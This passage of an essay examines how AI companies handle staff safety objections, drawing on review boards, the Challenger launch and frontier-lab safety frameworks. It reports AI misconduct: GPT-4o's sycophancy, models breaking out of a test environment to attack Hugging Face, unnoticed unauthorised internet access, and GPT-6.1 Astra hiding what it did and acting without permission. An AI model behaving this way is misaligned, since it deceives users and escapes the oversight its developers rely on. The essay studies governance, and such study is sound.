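Because the process can fail in all these ways, an employee might prefer to skip it and persuade a manager directly. But the outcome then depends on personalities and office politics, as it did for the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, more than half worked alone on their responsible-AI projects, and 11 volunteered their own time. One interviewee collected screenshots of a system's bad outputs and circulated them among influential colleagues to build support.

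A mandatory review spares people much of this pleading, because reviewers ask the same questions about every product. At one company that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, staff first had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to attend an optional review. Leaders later made it mandatory, and a participant said it had become part of the normal release process. Teams that expect a review also have a reason to look for problems beforehand.

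The process also creates the written record that senior leaders need to question a team's tests. Participants in the same study described leaders who read the release documents closely, asked how a team had chosen its tests, and pointed out results that the team might have cherry-picked.

Reviews can stop a project. Two users of the Canvas said working through it had shown them that a project was too risky to go ahead. Five said it had helped projects proceed, because people could see ways to deal with their concerns. Those five cases may also count as successes, if the teams did deal with the concerns. An objector usually wants the company to avoid a harm, and cancelling the project is only one way to do that.

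Reviews can cause considerable delays. One person in healthcare told Hadley and colleagues that full approval could take more than a year for a tool used with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Such a delay is easy to justify if the tool is dangerous, but if it is safe and useful, patients wait for something that might have helped them.

### Boards that can stop a project

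Eight of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees described a committee that reviewed their organisation's algorithms or AI. Five of the committees could stop a project and three could only advise.

| Sector | What the board reviews | How members join | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Depends on the risk | Volunteers | Advice only |
| Technology | Documentation | Volunteers | Advice only |
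| Health | Everything | Volunteers | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Volunteers | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | Part of the job | The co-chairs decide |
| Health | Whatever developers submit during development | Volunteers | Advice only |
| Finance | Everything, in more depth for higher risks | Part of the job | Consensus |
| Finance | Everything, in more depth for higher risks | Part of the job | Consensus |

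All four boards that reviewed everything could stop a project. So could all three boards whose members served as part of their jobs, compared with two of the five staffed by volunteers. With eight boards this could be chance, but the pattern makes sense because a company that takes a board seriously is likely to give it both authority and paid time. One interviewee said it was hard to get timely contributions from volunteers because their main jobs came first.

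Boards with real authority were concentrated in finance and health, where organisations were used to regulation and could add AI to their existing reviews. Ten of the 17 interviewees named a link to existing bodies or methods as a reason for success, making it the most cited reason. Thirteen named a conflict between responsible AI and profit as an obstacle. An employee at a technology company therefore has reason to be cautious about citing a successful hospital board as a model, because the hospital's habits and legal duties may matter more than the board's design.

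Hadley and colleagues concluded that review boards were among the more effective approaches, but their interviewees struggled to say what success would mean. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one interviewee suggested a strong brand and a lack of lawsuits. A board that approved everything could do well on all of these measures. Two interviewees wanted to count the mistakes that reviewers caught, which would be better evidence.

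Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where several groups recommended a much stronger power. They wanted people and committees at many levels to be able to veto an AI system, with no possibility that anyone could overrule the decision. This would prevent an executive from simply ignoring a board. But it would give the same protection to a mistaken objection, and the mistakes add up. Suppose ten people each have a veto, and each would wrongly block 5% of acceptable products. If they make their mistakes independently, the company loses

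1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or about 40% of its acceptable products. A single board that applies a published minimum standard avoids most of that loss while still taking the decision away from the product team.

Such a board can serve as a launch gate, a check that a product must pass before release, where someone can withhold approval. The advocate quoted by Duran and colleagues meant this arrangement when describing a team that "cannot ship" below the minimum bar. For the interview software, the bar might be a maximum difference in scores between equally qualified applicants with and without a stammer. The company should set the bar before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise, the product team will be tempted to argue for a limit its software already meets.

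The studies suggest that a review is most likely to change a product if people outside the product team decide its scope and risk rating, and it starts while the design can still change. Someone must be able to refuse approval, and someone must repeat the test after the team says it has fixed the problem. No study has compared companies with and without these features, so this is an inference from the failures practitioners described.

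Ahlawat and colleagues propose that a company check its own process by counting how often it approves a product change that exceeds the limit on a bias measure. If 20 changes exceeded the limit last year and the company approved 19 of them, the limit is only advisory. Some of those 19 decisions may have been right, but a company that keeps making exceptions should either enforce the limit or explain why it is wrong. An employee who cannot get this figure can ask for a recent example of a product that the review delayed. If nobody can think of one, the employee should not rely on the review alone, and may need a formal dissent procedure that obliges someone to answer.

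### Google's weapons pledge

A company's leaders can abandon even a clear standard. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. That June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and within days published a set of AI principles.

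The staff had changed the decision about Maven, but the principles gave them less than they had asked for. Google promised not to develop weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Pichai wrote in *AI at Google: our principles* that the company would continue to work with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. It is debatable whether software that analyses drone footage counts as a weapon, so a later team could have proposed a project like Maven and argued that it complied with the principles.

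The pledge had some influence. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it lacked. The second reason might have been enough alone, so it is hard to know how much the principles mattered. But an employee who objected to a military project could now cite the company's published rule, which the signatories of the Maven letter could not.

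In February 2025 Google revised its AI principles, removing the list of applications it had promised not to pursue, including weapons. In a blog post about the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together to support national security. Google still promised human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

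There is a serious argument for the change, since a democracy's armed forces may need good AI to defend people. But under the old text, a product failed internal review if it was a weapon. Under the new one, the reviewer has to judge whether the oversight is adequate and whether the likely use is consistent with international law. Those are reasonable questions, but they leave far more room for disagreement, and an employee who objects to all weapons work no longer has a rule to cite.

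## The launch decision: how objections are overruled

An objection that survives the reviews reaches someone who can postpone the release, usually a product leader or a senior executive. Everyone involved can see what a delay would disrupt, because other teams' plans and the company's promises to customers depend on the launch date. The predicted harm is much harder to estimate, and it may never happen.

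The decision depends heavily on whether objectors must show that the product is dangerous or its supporters must show that it is safe. Suppose the best available evidence gives a product a 20% chance of causing serious harm. A company that delays only when serious harm is more likely than not will launch it, while one that launches only when the chance is below 1% will wait.

A company can require proof that a product is safe before launching it, or require proof that it is dangerous before stopping the launch. Neither rule suits every product. Nobody can prove that a complex product is safe in every use, so a company that waited for such proof would release nothing. Under deadline pressure, though, a company can start requiring proof of danger without anyone having decided to, even when the harm would be severe or hard to undo.

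### The Challenger launch

The best-studied example comes from spaceflight. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the shuttle Challenger in cold weather. They were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of each booster. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that they used data from earlier flights to recommend a minimum temperature of 53°F. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The shuttle took off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

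Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the federal commission that investigated the accident that engineers normally had to show a flight was ready, but this time they had to prove it was unsafe. They could not prove it. No shuttle had launched below 53°F, and gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so the managers could argue that temperature was not the problem.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case because it looked like misconduct, with managers breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. Her definition of misconduct required a broken rule, so she set out to check the violations the commission had identified, as she explained in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. But her 1996 book found that nobody had broken the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk, according to the summary in Psych Safety's *The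 Challenger Launch Decision*. The managers had conformed to NASA's norms, which had changed.

Vaughan called the change "normalization of deviance". After a flight, engineers would find seal damage that the design did not allow for. They looked for the cause, made a repair such as adding heat-resistant putty, and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The next shuttle came back safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement. When they found more damage, they compared it with what NASA had already accepted, and the original design mattered less each time.

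The safe returns were much weaker evidence than they seemed. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would still have been

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38.

Even with a 10% risk per flight, the chance of 24 flights without a disaster would have been about 8%. Releasing 24 products without a disaster is therefore very weak evidence against a risk of a few per cent per release, especially if the next product is more powerful or will face new conditions.

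NASA was willing to miss a launch date when its rules required it. It had postponed the Challenger launch the day before, partly because crosswinds exceeded a written limit. It had no such limit for O-ring temperature. Thiokol's engineers in effect proposed one the night before the flight, but managers could launch in the cold without breaking any existing rule.

Vaughan's later article *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* criticised the common picture of managers as "amoral calculators" who break rules whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty. She cited an analysis of 17 cases of misconduct in public organisations that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Some cases do fit this picture. Executives who fixed the prices of electrical equipment knew it was illegal, and Ford compared the cost of redesigning its Pinto car with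 a monetary value for the deaths a redesign would prevent. But Vaughan argued that people in organisations mostly follow routines, which affect what they regard as a reasonable choice. She also warned that much of the research relied on accounts given after the event.

If she is right, a manager accused of trading safety for a deadline will often be sincerely confused. An objector might get further by asking what the original standard was, when the team first accepted a departure from it, and what evidence justified that decision.

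Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objected that Vaughan's account makes the launch look like routine business and the people who approved it like cogs. The criticism is fair when applied to the final decision. The engineers gave a clear recommendation, and their managers had the authority to accept it. Vaughan explains why overruling the engineers could seem reasonable to people who were not reckless, but those people are still responsible for the decision.

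### Good test results and uneasy testers

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company withdrew the update within days and explained the launch decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

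Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their reactions. Both looked good. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions the company informally called "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of those impressions alone. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

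The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it measured whether users approved of the model, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes contributed to the problem. A good score was therefore likely whether or not the expert testers were right. A metric is evidence against an expert's concern only if it would have looked worse had the concern been justified.

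The testers had not made a strong case, however. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy during the hands-on testing, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. "Slightly off" is too vague for an executive to do much with. Several transcripts of the model encouraging bad decisions would have been harder to dismiss, and a tester could have collected them in an afternoon.

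The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. But the people who approved the launch seem to have followed procedure, as people at NASA did in Vaughan's account. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases, and it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. After withdrawing the update, it promised to treat problems like these as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.

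OpenAI wrote this account and did not name the people who made the decision, but the main point is credible because the company had little reason to invent an embarrassing admission. OpenAI could undo the launch, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. This makes the decision easier to defend than NASA's, but people had already used the model for several days, and some were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

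### Answering with the release schedule

Whoever approved the GPT-4o update had at least seen test results. Two other OpenAI employees worried that the company was not gathering enough evidence. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described emails in which they told top executives that the newest models were running tests without appropriate monitoring. They thought the company needed that monitoring to judge how advanced the models were and to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

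According to the employees, OpenAI added no safeguards in response. Some months later, in July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of other organisations.

The reply, as reported, treated the release date as settled, so any monitoring had to fit into the time that remained. It did not address whether the monitoring was adequate. It also left the employees with a burden of proof they could hardly meet, because a lab that does not monitor its tests cannot tell whether a test with no reported problems was safe or whether a problem went unnoticed. NASA's engineers, by contrast, could inspect the boosters after every flight. *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covering the same reporting, adds that a later review at OpenAI found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that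 nobody had detected at the time.

It is less clear that the refusal caused the attacks. The monitoring employees wanted would have prevented them only if it had detected the breakout and someone had stopped the models in time. In a post about preparing a later model for release, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, judging by tests it ran afterwards. If so, the company had effective protection but did not apply it to this test. That supports the employees' general worry, though the protection may have differed from the monitoring they wanted. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, so models can also break out at companies with different managers and procedures.

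A company can encourage employees to speak and still overrule them when the schedule is tight. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged that it needed to improve its safety practices faster, and said it had slowed some development. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that employees had until then been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly.

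Competition can make a schedule feel fixed. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that some staff had raised concerns about information security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain details of OpenAI's technology relatively easily. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Five people familiar with the matter said employees took these concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

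That conclusion is an inference about other people's motives, and Reuters does not quote an executive giving competition as the reason. OpenAI said it invested heavily in security and kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. One source said that in August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. The warnings may have contributed to that decision, but the models' attacks on outside systems a month earlier are a likelier trigger.

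A rival's release makes it more expensive for a company to delay its own product, but the product's risks stay the same. If the rival's model is equally dangerous and about to be released, the delay may prevent little harm. But each company in a race can say this about the others, and then none of them waits. An executive who uses this argument should therefore say which product the rival is expected to release and when. Competition is a poor argument against better security, because a company that loses its research to a competitor also loses the lead it was trying to keep.

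### Meta's chatbots and "Mark decision"

The accusation that Mark Zuckerberg blocked limits on Meta's chatbots is based on internal messages that New Mexico obtained for its lawsuit against the company. A court filing made the messages public in January 2026, and they are more mixed than the accusation suggests.

Meta released its AI companions in early 2024. That January, Reuters reports, its head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18, which he did not think was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the company's head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. A February message from another employee said that Zuckerberg also opposed such characters, and wanted to keep sexually explicit conversations away from at least the younger teenagers. The objectors seem to have got the instruction they wanted,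 but the people building the product still had to carry it out, and in April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* found overtly sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots.

Other objections failed outright. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and favoured presenting them in terms of choice and "non-censorship". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could switch the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the approach to sexualised companions was unwise. He asked whether the company really wanted its products to be known for this, and predicted a backlash.

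"Mark decision" is very hard for an employee to answer because it includes no reasoning that they could dispute, and a junior employee cannot easily find out what the chief executive decided or what his staff had told him about the risk. Anyone who relays such a decision should also relay the reason for it, so that the objector can point out a mistaken assumption.

None of the documents cited in the filing is a message or memo by Zuckerberg, so its account of his views comes from other people's summaries. The state also chose which messages to present. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused it of "cherry-picking" and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit chatbots and underage characters. He was right about those two limits, but they do not explain the refusal of parental controls.

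At the trial, the state presented internal tests in which Meta's chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. The figure does not establish what executives knew in early 2024. In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version. Fortune (2026) reported that in April New Mexico asked for a court-appointed monitor who could investigate Meta's systems and receive confidential reports from its employees. A monitor would at least give employees someone to approach who does not answer to the chief executive. Meta called the state's strategy misguided and said the proposed mandates infringed on parental rights and free expression.

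### A launch that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The decision followed concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

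OpenAI shelved a new model even though it was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. She said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

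These researchers were in a stronger position than the people who had tested GPT-4o, because they could compare the model's results on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want, with those of the previous model. Because the measurements supported the objection, the case does not show whether OpenAI would keep its 2025 promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence alone.

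The timing also made it easier for OpenAI to wait. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) noted that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The researchers' findings were the reason for stopping this model, but the same findings might not have stopped it a year earlier.

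The stop turned out to be short. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented a newer model for demanding work, and the company's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November. Customers waited about two to seven weeks beyond the planned October debut for a new model. An executive who calls a date immovable should be able to explain what the company would lose from a delay of that length.

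### The cases nobody hears about

Most of the objections in these cases failed, at least at first:

| Case | Who objected | Who decided | Reason given | Outcome | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, January 1986 | Thiokol's engineers | Managers at Thiokol and NASA | Not enough evidence that cold made the launch unsafe | Launch, seven deaths | Federal inquiry, archives, later research |
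| Meta's AI companions, early 2024 | Safety and policy staff | Zuckerberg, according to employees | Choice and "non-censorship" | Some limits, but no parental controls; teenagers lost access in 2026 | Documents selected by the state suing Meta |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | OpenAI, which named no individual | Users in the trial liked it | Launch, withdrawal within days | The company's own account |
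| Monitoring of OpenAI's tests, before July 2026 | Two employees | OpenAI executives | The release schedule | No new safeguards, according to the employees | Emails seen by reporters, unnamed staff |
| OpenAI's information security, from before late 2022 | Several employees | Senior leaders | None reported; some staff suspected competition | Company moved engineers to security in August 2026 | Unnamed sources, company's reply |
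| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI | More deception and unauthorised action than its predecessor | No release | Company statements, press interview |

Published cases, including these, are a poor guide to how often companies ignore good warnings, because objections that worked seldom become public. Groundless objections rarely become public either, because when executives overrule one and nothing goes wrong, reporters have no story and the objector has little reason to bring it up.

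Public cases could overstate how often companies overrule sound objections. Suppose, for illustration, that employees at one company raise 100 serious objections, of which 40 are sound and 60 are groundless. The company acts on 30 of the sound ones and overrules the other 10, along with 40 of the groundless ones. Five of the 10 overruled sound objections lead to public scandals, and the press hears about one of the 30 that the company acted on. The public then knows of six sound objections, of which the company overruled five, or 83%. In fact it overruled 25% of the sound objections, and it was right to overrule 40 of the 50 objections that it did.

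The real proportions are unknown and could be much worse. Some harms stay hidden, so the public cases may also leave out sound warnings that companies overruled.

The same mistake weakened the engineers' case against launching Challenger. The night before the launch, the participants compared the temperatures of earlier flights that had damaged seals. Damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather, so they saw no clear pattern. They left out the flights without damage, nearly all of which were in warm weather. Including them would have made the pattern clear. All four launches below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones.

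To find out whether overruling objections makes harm more likely, a researcher would also need to study launches that went ahead over an objection and turned out well, and launches to which nobody objected. These are the equivalent of the shuttle flights without O-ring damage. Vaughan could reconstruct years of decisions about the O-rings because NASA had documented them and the records were in the National Archives. For AI products, most of the evidence is in the companies' own messages and launch files, which outsiders usually see only after something has gone wrong.

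## Safety frameworks at frontier labs

A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards, and who decides. Frontier labs use these frameworks to try to set limits before they need them. NASA, by contrast, had no written temperature limit for the O-rings when it launched Challenger. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

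Safety frameworks cover only the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or AI systems that sabotage the company running them, so the tester who worried about applicants who stammer could not cite a framework to support that concern.

### How a concern becomes a rule

Suppose a safety researcher believes that a new model could help a science graduate make a biological weapon. Without a safety framework, she has to convince an executive that the danger is real and that it justifies a delay. Under a framework, the lab has already decided what to do if the danger is real, so she only has to argue about whether the model has reached a capability threshold, which is a specified level of ability that triggers further duties for the lab.

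Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. The lab runs evaluations to test for this ability. A model that has it must have safeguards, and Anthropic has promised at least its existing "ASL-3" protections. These include programs that block dangerous requests, limits on who can have the blocks removed, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model. Internal experts write up the evidence, other staff comment on it, and named people decide.

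A framework can also shift the burden of proof. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Researchers who objected no longer had to prove that the model was dangerous, as the engineers had to before the Challenger launch, and only had to find a serious hole in the argument that it was safe. The drawback is that people can disagree about whether an argument is good enough, while anyone can check the result of a fixed test.

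Timing is a weakness of these frameworks, because labs use their most capable models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. During that time, a model can sabotage research or help a malicious employee. Anthropic's policy is to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. Staff are already using the model by then, so an employee who objects to internal use has to speak up well before the analysis appears.

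### Who advises, who decides and who can change the rule

The three best-known frameworks assign final decisions to different people. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Internal experts, with comments from other staff and usually from outsiders | A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders | Safety staff, who prepare the case that a model is safe enough |
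| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The "appropriate" corporate governance body |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must both approve some decisions | The board's Safety and Security Committee; the board can reverse a decision | Google's internal councils |
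| What happens if rivals take more risk | The company can go ahead partly for that reason, if the board and the trust approve | The company can lower its requirements, but has to say so publicly | The company's approach may depend on whether others adopt similar protections |
| Who changes the rule | The chief executive and the officer propose, and the board approves after consulting the trust | The advisory group recommends, and the company's leadership decides | Google, after periodic reviews |

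Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the shareholders, helps choose the company's board. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy requires that officer's approval as well as the chief executive's, which gives an objector a second person to persuade, but it does not specify what happens if the two disagree. An objector at Google DeepMind would find it harder to tell whom to approach, because the framework assigns the decision to a body and names no individual.

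Many frameworks are vaguer than these three. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, and it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

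Nuclear power is a demanding comparison for an industry as young as AI. The researchers also scored companies' written policies, which may differ from their practices, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. But a company that copied the best governance commitment from each of its peers would have scored 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%. Most of that gap is hard to excuse, because a company can name the person who can stop a launch without any new science.

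*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) found that senior staff and committees still make the major decisions about whether to proceed, but AI systems increasingly filter the evidence. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. A researcher who has read the records herself may therefore know something that nobody else at the company does.

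### Citing the company's own promise

A safety framework gives a researcher who objects an unusually strong argument, because the company itself wrote and published the rule. An executive can hardly dismiss the objection as the researcher's personal ethics. The argument also links a moral concern to the organisation's stated values, the approach Mayer and colleagues found most persuasive. The researcher can quote the threshold and ask for evidence that the model is below it, without calling anyone unethical.

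The argument is weaker than it looks because the company also interprets the rule. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. But an employee who thinks a compliant release is too dangerous has no breach to report. She can instead comment on the draft of the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models. The company sends that feedback to the people who approve the report, and afterwards to the board and the trust.

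The company can also amend the rule. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed, poorer tests. The reason is plausible and the lapse was trivial. Outsiders know about it only because Anthropic disclosed it. Still, the company missed a standard and then relaxed it, and larger departures from standards became normal at NASA in the same way.

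A more important change came in May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first put its ASL-3 security standard into force. The standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but an employee who had planned to object that a determined colleague could steal the model could no longer cite the standard.

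### The account of GPT-4 Turbo

People can also get around a safety rule by claiming that it does not apply. In 2023 a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed OpenAI's models before release. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the board. Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who denied saying so.

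Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included the exchange in material he gave to directors before they dismissed Altman in November 2023, so the people who collected it were making a case against Altman. Altman may have misled Murati, or he may have misunderstood legal advice on a narrower point. The exchange also doesn't establish whether the model skipped the review. After Altman returned, OpenAI hired a law firm to investigate his dismissal. The company reported in March 2024 that the directors had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or security. That conclusion does not establish what the lawyer had told Altman.

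If the account is accurate, a spoken remark about what the lawyers thought almost served as an exemption. Murati asked the lawyer directly, which took little effort and worked, and any employee can do the same. A company can make such checks routine by accepting an exemption only in writing, with the reason and the name of the person who granted it.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic openly made a far larger change in version 3.0 of its safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed the promise in its earlier policies not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. That promise had implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned several stronger ones, including security against theft by foreign states, into recommendations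 for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on, it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the least careful developers would set the pace. Williams and Freund report a second reason. Reaching a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

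Events two weeks earlier illustrate the second problem. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case about the risks of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but it relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like" and admitted that ruling this out was getting harder. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Version 3.0 then dropped this threshold and kept only a higher one. The timing is consistent both with Anthropic replacing a test that no longer worked and with Anthropic removing a rule it would soon have had to obey.

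Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. The old policy had an escape clause that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic had not corrected the widespread impression that it would pause regardless. Williams and Freund thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also argued that a company so worried about collective action problems should push harder for regulation.

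They were still fairly positive, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise they did not expect it to keep. They also valued two additions, the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals. The goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, a goal it had set and assessed itself.

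Under Anthropic's old policy, a researcher who showed that a model's risk was unacceptable could say that the company had promised not to release it. Releasing it anyway could have breached the policy. Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic can overrule the objection, but it has to explain whether the benefits justify the risk. If its argument depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the trust must approve. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. The researcher is more likely to get a reasoned answer than before, but can no longer cite a rule that might have prevented the release.

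Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on facts about other companies. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Safety researchers can seldom find out what a rival will have in six months, even though they can test their own company's model.

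The definition of "highly capable" has kept changing too. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were only keeping overall progress steady, even if progress would be far slower without them. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company had announced by November that it might soon meet the definition.

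Anthropic has since paused model releases without being obliged to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This is evidence against the fear that a company would never pause unless it had promised to. But a policy page updated two days later (Anthropic, 2026) still listed the July version as current. That version lets the company pause whenever it sees fit, so an employee who thought it was resuming too early could not cite a rule requiring it to wait.

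### When a law refers to the framework

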